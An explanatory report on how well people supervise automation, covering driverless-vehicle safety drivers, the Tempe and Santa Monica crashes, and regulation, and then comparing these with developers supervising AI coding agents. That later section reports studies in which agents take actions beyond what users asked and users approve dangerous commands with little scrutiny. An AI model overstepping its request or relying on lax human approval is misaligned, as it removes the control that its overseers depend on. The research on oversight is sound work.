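In July 2026, Aurora launched new trucks designed to run without an observer. A member of its roadside assistance team may ride in the rear seat on some trips, but not to supervise the driving. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* cites analysts who said that the truck makers PACCAR and Volvo had not fully approved operation without a human observer.

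### Taking the person out

Removing the safety driver solves the attention problem, but the vehicle must then handle every problem the driver used to catch. It has to detect its own faults and stop safely without help. The developer therefore needs evidence that the vehicle can do this before removing the driver.

Waymo describes gathering such evidence from simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads. Aurora uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its trucks are acceptably safe on particular routes and in particular conditions. It completed one for its new truck before launch, and the outside firm Edge Case reviewed Aurora's safety case and called it "well-structured", as Lockridge reports. However, Aurora set the standard itself, and a well-structured argument can still rest on weak data.

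Uneventful miles are weaker evidence than they may appear. In July 2026, Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". If incidents happen at random at a constant rate, a fleet that has none in a given distance can be 95% confident only that they are rarer than about three in that distance:

380,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 127,000 miles per incident

This relies on Tesla's own judgment of what counts as notable. It provides almost no information about deaths, which in ordinary driving occur tens of millions of miles apart.

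Miles driven with a safety driver are even harder to interpret, because the driver may have prevented crashes the developer needs to know about. For each takeover, the developer has to work out, usually in simulation, what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. This is a better way to learn how the car reacts than asking drivers to delay taking over to see what it does.

#### Help from a distance

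A driverless car may still get help from people working remotely. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo's remote assistants cannot drive the car, and it does not need them for anything safety-critical or time-critical. They give it information or advice, for example when it needs to move after an incident. Tesla's remote operators can also drive its robotaxis. They must judge speed and distance through cameras, over a connection that adds some delay. The fence and barricade crashes both happened during remote driving.

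Remote assistance suits people better than continuous watching because they respond to requests instead of waiting for a rare failure. Even Vasquez responded promptly when her car alerted her. But an assistant who answers requests cannot help with a mistake the car does not detect. A company that relies on remote assistance with nobody in the car therefore needs software that makes very few such mistakes.

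### A collision with nobody in the car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) confirms that the car was unoccupied, so it had no safety driver. It had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. The girl got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the road and crossed quickly, passing behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

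A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the side of the road. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the assistant was watching beforehand or could have prevented the crash.

According to CBS News, Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed. If Waymo's figures are right and the car braked at about 0.8 g, it needed roughly 3 metres to slow that much. Without braking, it would have covered that distance in about 0.4 seconds. The fastest reaction time that Tempe police cited for an average person was 0.6 seconds, so a supervisor who noticed the girl only when the software began to brake would probably have been too late.

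In the Tempe crash, an attentive person probably had time to make up for the software's failure, but in Santa Monica braking had already begun and a person could have added little to it. A careful driver might still have done better in Santa Monica by slowing down earlier, on seeing cars queued outside a school at drop-off time.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for the Santa Monica crash. In April 2026, its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) listed the case as ongoing, along with one from Austin, where a Waymo car passed a school bus while students were boarding. The federal road-safety regulator opened its own evaluation of the Santa Monica crash five days after it happened.

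## What do laws and standards now require of road tests with a safety driver?

In March 2018, Arizona required less of companies testing self-driving cars with a person inside than of companies testing empty ones. Executive Order 2015-09, in force when Uber began testing in the state, allowed both kinds of test. Its only rule about the automated driving was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, should direct the car's movement if necessary. On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, the governor issued Executive Order 2018-04, which made a company's duties depend mainly on whether anyone was in the car.

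A company testing with nobody inside had to send Arizona's transportation department a written statement confirming that its cars met federal vehicle standards or had an exemption, could reach a reasonably safe state on their own after a failure, and met the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. A company with a person in the car only had to obey existing laws and regulations, and did not have to file an application, a statement or a safety plan. According to the NTSB, Uber sent the department nothing before or during its Tempe tests because its cars always carried at least one operator.

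The department gave empty cars little extra scrutiny, since it had no process for checking whether the statements were true. But under the order, having a person in the car counted as a sufficient safeguard. The order did not require information on whether that person was trained, worked alone, or was checked to see that she was watching the road.

On 26 March, eight days after the crash, Governor Doug Ducey told the department to suspend Uber's testing. The order applied only to Uber, which had stopped its cars a week earlier, so it mainly kept the company from starting again. When the NTSB adopted its report 20 months after the crash, other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. The state had set up an Institute of Automated Mobility in October 2018 to do research and recommend policies, but had not changed the rules for testing. The NTSB said this "inaction" showed the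 state's shortcomings in safeguarding the public.

### The six recommendations

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It tracks each recommendation until it is closed and grades the responses. The table combines information from *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, an NTSB web page on its automated-vehicle investigations; a letter from the NTSB (2023) to the federal truck-safety regulator; and a list of open recommendations kept by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards.

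| Number | Addressed to | What the NTSB asked for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Make companies submit a safety self-assessment if they test, or intend to test, on public roads | Open in June 2026; response graded unacceptable by March 2023 |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how companies monitor their operators | Open in June 2026; response graded unacceptable by March 2023 |
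| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention | No closing date listed in August 2026 |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts review applications before the state grants a permit | No closing date listed in August 2026 |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to adopt the same two measures | Closed in December 2020; action graded acceptable |
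| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Finish its safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

The two closures achieved less than they appear to. The association only had to inform and encourage the states, which could ignore it. Uber had agreed to sell ATG to Aurora more than three years before the NTSB closed the recommendation to finish the safety management system, so the closure does not show that ATG ever finished the system. The four recommendations that would have put a duty on every company testing in Arizona or nationwide all appear to be open.

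### What federal rules cover

In the United States, NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A self-driving test car doesn't fit this division well, because the software drives and a person supervises it. The NTSB warned that it may not be obvious who controls such a car, and that weak federal and state rules leave the public exposed to unsafe testing.

Federal vehicle standards did not stop Uber from modifying the Volvo and testing it in Tempe. The car met all of the standards when it left the factory, and it still met them after Uber added sensors and computers. Switching off its automatic emergency braking did not break any federal standard either, because none required a car to have it.

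#### Voluntary self-assessments

In 2017, NHTSA published guidance that listed 12 safety topics, including how a system detects objects and what it does after a failure. It encouraged developers to publish a self-assessment covering these topics. Submitting one was voluntary, and NHTSA did not approve or evaluate the assessments it received. The guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the person in the driver's seat was "reasonable and appropriate".

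By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted a report. That January, 62 companies had held permits to test in California with a person in the car, so at most about a quarter of them had taken part. The reports varied greatly in detail. Uber submitted its report in November 2018, nearly eight months after the crash.

NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory. In a letter to the NTSB's chairman, its acting head, James Owens, wrote that developers had not agreed on how to judge the information in terms of safety. He called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and said the agency would reconsider when there was more consensus. He asked the NTSB to grade this response as acceptable, but the NTSB had not done so by 2023.

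Owens had a point about the software, because there was no agreed test of whether a prototype recognised pedestrians well enough, and the NTSB accepted that one would be hard to develop. But his argument is much weaker for the safety driver, because a regulator does not need such a test to ask how many people are in the car, how long they drive, and how often someone reviews the cabin video.

#### Crash reports

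NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 now requires the companies it names to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Before the order, the agency learned of such crashes haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 narrowed the order. Several companies no longer have to report the same crash, and a company with no crashes no longer has to file a monthly report confirming that. The order also no longer covers some kinds of crash that had seldom led to follow-up. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), most crashes that companies previously had to report are still covered. The agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025, and 787 involving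 Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its contact with companies under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

These reports can reveal a pattern of crashes, but they come too late to catch a safety driver who has stopped watching, because a driver can look at a phone for months without hitting anything. Uber found 18 phone-rule violations before the Tempe crash. A regulator would have wanted that kind of warning, but a duty to report crashes would not have revealed the violations.

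#### Proposals since 2025

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for evaluating and overseeing vehicles with automated driving systems (*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, 2025). Any conditions it set for safety drivers would bind only the companies that chose to join. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, responded by calling for strong local oversight and more transparency. The proposal may have stalled, since it does not appear in NHTSA's July 2026 summary of its work on automated vehicles.

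That work follows a framework the Department of Transportation announced in April 2025. Its aims are to prioritise the safety of automated vehicles on public roads, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and let companies deploy the vehicles commercially. Much of the activity since then has concerned vehicles without driver's controls. Between March and June 2026, for example, NHTSA proposed adapting its standards on gear displays, windscreen wipers, tyre placards and brakes to such vehicles.

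The framework also made exemptions from vehicle standards easier to obtain. Between 2016 and 2025, NHTSA granted exemptions for research and demonstrations to more than 460 imported automated vehicles, and it now considers American-built ones too. NHTSA attaches conditions to each exemption and could use them to require a company to monitor its safety drivers. However, a company needs an exemption only if its vehicle does not meet the standards. Uber's Volvos met them, and a company that modifies an ordinary production car today can usually avoid this oversight too.

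Two developments in 2026 could lead to stricter rules, though neither sets a rule for monitoring the person who supervises a prototype. In March, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. In June, the United States voted with China, Japan and Europe to adopt a global technical regulation under the United Nations. The draft regulation on which NHTSA had sought comments would require manufacturers to have a safety case and a safety management system, which the NTSB had wanted Uber to finish. The draft also covers how people and the driving system interact. But NHTSA presents the regulation as a framework for fully driverless vehicles and has not yet made it part of its own standards.

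#### A person in the seat as the safeguard

Federal policy on trucks has relied on the same assumption as Arizona's order. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates commercial trucks and buses, saw no need to revise its rules for Levels 0 to 3, because a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel of such vehicles at all times. The NTSB replied in its 2023 letter that this assumed the driver would be unaffected by complacency and would take over when the system failed, which neither research nor its own investigations supported.

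The NTSB also questioned whether existing limits on truck drivers' hours, which were designed for people who steer, suit people who monitor automation. It suggested that the agency look at total hours, how often drivers take breaks, and ways to keep them engaged.

An attentive safety driver also needs a way to take control. The same letter describes a minor crash in Las Vegas involving a driverless shuttle on its first day of carrying passengers. The attendant on board was paying attention, but the shuttle had no conventional controls and did not give him an adequate way to take over. Both the Las Vegas shuttle and the Uber car in Tempe would have met a rule that only required a person on board.

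### California and Pennsylvania

States can fill the gap, and some had begun to do so by 2019. In June of that year, 21 states had no regulations on testing automated vehicles. The other 29 had some kind of policy, but Arizona was one of them, so having a policy did not mean much. The NTSB compared Arizona with two states that asked for more:

| For tests with a person in the car, in 2019 | Arizona | California | Pennsylvania |
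|---|---|---|---|
| State approval | None | Compulsory permit | Voluntary permit |
| Training | No specific rule | Specialised training | A plan covering driving, spotting hazards and how the system works |
| Attention | No specific rule | Operator must control the car or actively monitor it | The same, plus company measures against fatigue and inattention |
| Earlier testing | None required | In controlled conditions | In simulation and on a closed course |
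| Crew | No specific rule | At least one operator | Above 25 mph, two people or one with enhanced training |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews each application and can ask for more information before it issues a permit. The state requires the operator to actively monitor the car, a rule Vasquez would have broken. That rule does not itself require the company to check that the operator is watching. Of the three states, only Pennsylvania asked companies what they would do about inattention.

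The researchers Koopman and Osyk criticised California's requirement to report how often test cars leave autonomous mode, because it could reward the wrong behaviour. The NTSB explains that a company that wants a low number could let its system stay engaged in situations where a more cautious company would have it hand over control. For the same reason, a company might discourage safety drivers from taking over early.

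California's DMV began a broad revision of its rules in April 2025, but in September 2026 the rules still required a person in Tesla's Bay Area robotaxis.

#### The condition that came out of Tempe

Pennsylvania had no guidance on testing when Uber first ran its cars in Pittsburgh. The state's transportation department published guidance in July 2018. Members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the Tempe crash and Uber's way of testing had significantly influenced the document. A company applied by acknowledging 12 safety criteria and submitting either a plan for reducing risks or the self-assessment it had prepared for NHTSA.

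That influence is clearest in the condition for roads with a speed limit above 25 mph, where a company had to either put a second operator in the front of the car or give a single operator enhanced training. Speed is a reasonable basis for the rule because, at the braking rate police measured on Mill Avenue, a car needs about 23 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 74 feet from 45 mph, not counting reaction time.

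However, the guidance's alternative to a second person was weak. A company could instead provide evidence of an "enhanced performance driver training plan", which suggests driving skill more than the ability to stay attentive. Vasquez's three weeks of training had not kept her watching the road. Uber could have formally met this condition in Tempe with one operator in each car if it had trained its operators further.

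All six companies testing in Pennsylvania in 2019 used two operators. All six had also obtained permits voluntarily, and the department asked each for more documents or explanations before approving its application. The NTSB did not say how much these requests improved safety, but they show that reviewers found gaps in what the companies first submitted. After the crash, Uber used two-person crews on its slow Pittsburgh loop, which was more than the guidance required.

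Pennsylvania later replaced its voluntary system with a 2022 law, Act 130, which requires companies to get a certificate of compliance from the state's transportation department. The law also makes it possible to run vehicles with nobody inside.

Arizona does not seem to have followed, since the two recommendations addressed to it still appear to be open.

### Guidance from industry and the British code

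SAE International, the engineering body that defined the six levels of driving automation, issued guidelines for testing prototypes on the road in March 2015, three years before the Uber crash. The guidelines, known as J3018, assume that a person in the car supervises the test. According to the NTSB, they cover training and overseeing operators, choosing routes, moving to more complex roads in stages, and when and how the operator or the system should end automated driving. They do not set performance criteria or test procedures, so a company could follow them loosely and still claim to have followed them.

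Later guidance focuses more on the safety driver's job. In November 2019, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE, published a best practice on selecting, training and overseeing "in-vehicle fallback test drivers", its name for safety drivers. The British standards body BSI published PAS 1884, a guide to safety operators in automated vehicle trials, in 2021. Another standard, UL 4600, covers the safety case for finished vehicles at Levels 4 and 5, and the NTSB did not expect it to include much about how to test prototypes.

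None of this guidance is law, but it can still have legal effect if a regulator makes it a condition of a permit, or if a court uses it to judge what a careful company would have done. Otherwise, the companies most likely to follow it are those that already take supervision seriously.

Britain's code of practice for trials is also mostly advisory. A company can test on public roads without a special permit if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator, who may be outside the vehicle, is ready and able to take control. The code recommends that companies prepare a safety case, train their safety drivers and keep them alert, for example by limiting their hours. Ignoring the code is not in itself an offence, but it may count against a company in a dispute over liability.

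This is stricter than Arizona's approach in 2018 because the government at least describes what good supervision involves. As in Arizona then, though, a company can begin a trial without an official first approving its plan for the safety driver.

### The case for light rules

Supporters of light rules can accept that testing is risky and still argue that regulators know too little to write good requirements, that developers need real roads to improve their systems, and that delay would mean more deaths if automated cars eventually save lives. The NTSB agrees that automated driving could prevent crashes. It also acknowledges that no comprehensive study has measured whether stricter state rules make testing safer, and that California's and Pennsylvania's rules may not be the best approach.

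A rule can also become outdated, or a company can satisfy it with paperwork. Uber had a written phone policy, a disciplinary scheme and cameras in its cars. It could have described all three in an application, and a reviewer who read only that description might have been impressed.

Critics reply that light rules leave the safety driver with a duty she may be unable to perform. On the day of the NTSB's meeting, Consumer Reports (2019) called self-driving tests "the Wild West" and said the federal transportation department and many states were failing to make sure companies tested safely. Its car-testing director, Jake Fisher, said that without effective driver monitoring, any person in the car was "being set up to fail".

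Evidence from the stricter states also weakens the claim that requiring applications stifles development. California had issued 62 permits for tests with a safety driver by January 2019, and six companies volunteered for Pennsylvania's review. Many companies were therefore willing to answer a regulator's questions, though these figures don't show how many others stayed away or went to Arizona instead.

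A permit application would have been most useful in Tempe if reviewers had asked for records as well as policies. If they had asked how many cabin videos Uber's managers had checked in the previous month, they would have learned that Uber had no answer, and could have refused a permit for one-person crews until it did. The state could have done this without understanding Uber's software or deciding how good a self-driving car has to be.

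## When can a person be relied on to watch automation that rarely fails?

A regulator with Uber's video records could have judged how well the company checked its operators, but not how many dangerous mistakes those operators would stop. That depends on how often the car makes a dangerous mistake and how often its monitor, the person watching it, misses one:

uncaught failures per mile = dangerous failures per mile × chance that the monitor misses one

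The figures below are hypothetical.

| Case | Dangerous failures | Monitor misses | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early software | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1 million miles |
| Software ten times better, monitor unchanged | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 10 million miles |
| Software ten times better, monitor ten times worse | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 1 per 1 million miles |
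| Software ten times better, monitor twenty times worse | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 1 per 500,000 miles |

In the third case, much better software has not reduced the risk at all, and in the last case the risk has doubled. Even then the monitor is useful, because without her the car would have an uncaught failure every 10,000 miles, so these figures are not a reason to remove her. But a company can't assume that better software makes testing safer until it has checked how well the monitor still catches failures.

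A person watching automation could miss a larger share of its faults as the automation improves, even if they stay just as alert. Engineers tend to fix common and obvious faults first, so the faults that remain may be harder to notice.

### Evidence about the supervisor

Koopman and Osyk (2019) argued in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a safety case for road testing has to cover the supervisor as well as the software. A company would need to show that its safety drivers are alert enough to respond to failures in time, that they respond correctly, and that the car fails in ways, and at a rate, that people can supervise.

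One account describes how supervision changes as self-driving software matures. If a car tries to leave the road every few seconds, the company should stop testing. If the software fails fairly often, the driver expects trouble and probably stays attentive, though she may get tired. The next stage is the worst, because failures are rare enough for her attention to drift but still common enough to be dangerous. Eventually the software fails so seldom that even a fairly disengaged driver is good enough.

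If this is right, a company should supervise its drivers more strictly as its software improves from immature to moderately good. Uber did the opposite in 2017 when it removed the second operator from each car.

#### Does the miss rate really rise that fast?

Drivers need not become less alert as dangerous failures become rarer. Koopman and Osyk illustrated their argument with hypothetical curves, and a company can try to keep drivers alert through measures such as spoken prompts or shorter stints. Frequent harmless mistakes by the automation might also keep a driver watching.

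The miss rate also cannot exceed 100%. A monitor who misses one failure in 1,000 could get up to 1,000 times worse, but one who misses 28%, the share of drivers who crashed in two of the Volvo track experiments, could get at most 3.6 times worse. With the second monitor, if the software failed a tenth as often, uncaught failures would fall to about a third of their old rate or lower. The paradox in the table therefore requires a monitor who was excellent to begin with, which is roughly what a company assumes when it relies on one professional driver per car.

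Laboratory studies found that people detect fewer failures when failures are rare, but the existing data don't establish the size of this effect. The Munich simulator study comes closest to a comparison in a car, but its two groups had only three collisions in total, far too few to estimate a rate.

Measuring how often safety drivers miss dangerous failures would take millions of miles of road testing. To be 95% confident that its drivers miss fewer than one in 1,000, a company would need to see about 3,000 such failures with no misses. At one failure per 1,000 miles, that takes 3 million miles. At one per 10,000 miles, it takes 30 million, and the software will have changed by then.

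### What a successful catch depends on

To catch a failure, a monitor has to be paying attention, recognise that the system will not cope, and take the right action in time. If she manages each step 99% of the time, whenever she has managed the one before, she catches about 97% of failures:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97

That is about 3 misses in 100, roughly 30 times as many as the hypothetical monitor in the first row. A person can do very well at each step and still miss more than 1 in 1,000.

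Six conditions affect these steps. Regular failures, and somebody checking on the monitor, help keep her attention on the task. An alert can bring her attention back. She needs a visible cue to recognise the problem, practice to respond correctly, and enough time for all of it. The Tempe job did badly on most of them:

| Condition | Vasquez's job in Tempe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | About 2.7 seconds to begin braking after the road straightened | Marginal |
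| Visible cue | Street lights made Herzberg visible, but nothing showed that the car had mispredicted her path | Partly met |
| Alert | Sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact | Not met |
| Practice at taking over | Three weeks of training, including motorised dummies, then months on the road | Mostly met |
| Frequency of failures | Minor corrections may have been common, but dangerous failures were probably rare | Probably poor |
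| Someone checking the monitor | No evidence that anyone had looked at her videos | Not met |

Training was the one condition that Uber mostly met, and it did not help much. The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor, so more training of the same kind would probably not have changed the outcome.

A good alert can make up for the rarity of failures, because the person watching no longer has to notice the problem unaided, but that person still needs enough time to respond. If an alert had sounded as the car left the bend and Vasquez had taken three seconds to respond, as she did at the handover earlier that evening, the car would still have reached Herzberg at about 24 mph.

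The easiest way to give an operator more time to react is to drive more slowly. At 25 mph, an operator who first saw Herzberg from 243 feet away would have had about six seconds to begin braking. The 25 mph limit Uber set when it resumed testing probably helped its operators more than it may appear.

### People who supervise coding agents

Many software developers now do a somewhat similar job when they supervise coding agents, which are AI programs that write software and can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. An agent may ask permission before some of these actions, so the user has to spot the occasional dangerous request in a long series that is almost all harmless.

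#### How often people catch a dangerous action

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has measured how often people miss a dangerous command. In a study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

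These results are terrible, but they may not apply to ordinary work. Anthropic was justifying a decision to replace most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, and people who click through prompts quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so part of the decline may reflect which testers got that far.

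The testers' miss rate in the study rose from about 83% to about 95%. This increase would cancel very little of the benefit of a better agent, but only because the testers were already providing so little protection that the miss rate had little room to rise.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. This alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but this may be because they want something different, which is a much more common reason to say no than danger.

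People without a software background also often allow an AI agent to do more than it was asked to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like email and payments. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately allowed 96 of 238 such actions, or 40%.

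Another group first set standing rules for categories such as spending or deleting, and allowed about 60%. Its members had mostly chosen the rule "ask", which sent the decision back to them, and they usually said yes when asked. Rarity can't explain these results, because more than a third of the actions were overreach. Some participants may have been happy with the extra action, so an approval wasn't necessarily a failure of attention.

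#### Why approval is difficult

An approval prompt is a poor cue if it doesn't show what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on one line, the least informative form. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports studied. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31, prompts did not make clear how the user's files would be affected.

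More information may help people supervise automation. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes to a file) less often approved several kinds of risky action without close review. Careful code review in general made little difference. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

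Knowing about the danger did not seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Those who had heard of problems may have been more honest about their habits, since the data are self-reported.

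Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave agents more independence tended to scrutinise requests less. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so nobody could later check how well most of them had supervised, much as nobody checked Vasquez.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that someone who keeps approving an action may be tired of being asked, so designers of these tools should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

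#### What changes with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they get used to it. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. According to a summary in the blog article *Measuring AI agent autonomy in production*, the share of sessions in which users automatically approve all actions grows from about 20% to over 40% as they gain experience.

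An optimistic interpretation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the overall work and step in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention than clicking through prompts. Anthropic adds that the tool asks for approval by default, so some of the change may just be users choosing the settings they prefer.

The increase in interruptions may be less impressive than it looks, because experienced users probably give the agent longer tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about five actions per message in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts. Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough rate of interruptions per action:

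| User | Turns interrupted | Actions per turn | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or novice | 5% | 5 | 1 per 100 actions |
| Experienced or expert | 9% | 12 | 1 per 133 actions |

By this measure, experienced users interrupt slightly less. The calculation is crude, since one study grouped people by how long they had used the tool and the other by how well they seemed to understand the task. But it shows that interrupting more often per turn is not good evidence of closer watching. Neither study shows how many interruptions prevented harm.

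*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check on the interruption figures, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and corrected or complained about the result in another 45.7%. These users were early adopters, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code, so the two sources partly cover the same product.

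Coding agents fail often if their users object to something in half of all turns, but most of these mistakes are annoying rather than dangerous. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A developer can therefore get plenty of practice at correcting an agent and very little at stopping a harmful action, and the same may have been true of Vasquez.

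Agents can also ask for help, so users don't have to notice every problem themselves. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask. Both findings could be true, because interruptions are also rare. But an agent that asks when it is unsure still gives no warning when it is confidently wrong, and Uber's software gave no warning either.

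### Pausing, undoing and having only seconds

A coding agent can wait at a permission prompt for as long as its user needs, whereas a safety driver may have only two or three seconds to act. The user can reread the command or ask a colleague about it. The user can also test the code afterwards and restore an earlier version if it is bad, but Herzberg's death could not be reversed.

The blog article on Anthropic's figures puts the share of irreversible actions at only 0.8%. That is reassuring for any single action but less so for a whole session. Anthropic reports about four turns in a typical session and around ten actions per turn. If the 0.8% applied to such sessions, an irreversible action would occur in roughly one session in three:

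4 × 10 × 0.008 = 0.32

Most of these would presumably be harmless, such as sending an email the user wanted to send. But some would be dangerous, and a user who has learned that nearly everything can be undone may not notice an action that can't be.

More time helps only if people use it. Anthropic's testers could look at the dangerous command for as long as they liked, and most approved it. In other respects, a safety driver has an easier task than a developer. A person in the road is easier to recognize as a danger than a line of code, which may mean nothing to the person reading it. A safety driver's main job is also to watch, whereas a developer usually has other work to do, and that is when complacency appears in experiments.

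The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that people approve too readily in both settings, probably in part because of a long run of harmless events. A miss rate measured on permission prompts is not an estimate of how often a safety driver would miss a pedestrian. Software designers also have a remedy that carmakers mostly lack. They can make more actions reversible and ask for approval only before the few that aren't. In Wu and colleagues' survey, more than half of the answers about what would justify more independence were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

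### Can a law require effective oversight?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, decide not to use it, override it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that they need to understand what the system can and cannot do.

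These requirements are sensible, and several match the conditions above, but they mostly describe abilities, which a person can have without using. The Tempe job would have looked quite good by this list, because Vasquez was trained and could override the system at once. But she lacked time, a useful alert and anyone checking that she was watching.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias looks especially weak. Volvo's volunteers crashed even though they had been told what the car could not handle, and developers who knew of problems with agents were no more careful about approving the agents' actions. Awareness may be worth having, but a company should not count it as a safeguard without evidence that it changes behaviour.

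Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor, raises a broader objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask of them. He says the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms and make it easier for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility. He also told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

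His argument fits Arizona's 2018 rules fairly well, since they treated a person's mere presence in the car as a safeguard. Human oversight still has some value, however. An attentive operator could probably have stopped the car in Tempe, and even a monitor who misses one failure in 50 catches the other 49.

Green would require agencies to justify both their use of an algorithm and the form of oversight they propose, with empirical evidence that the oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review. Koopman and Osyk want something similar from companies testing cars. For a coding agent, a company can get such evidence fairly cheaply by planting harmless test commands among real prompts and counting how many people refuse them. A car company can't stage a dangerous failure in traffic, so it would have to combine tests on a closed course, where drivers expect trouble, with cabin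 video showing how they spend the uneventful hours on the road.
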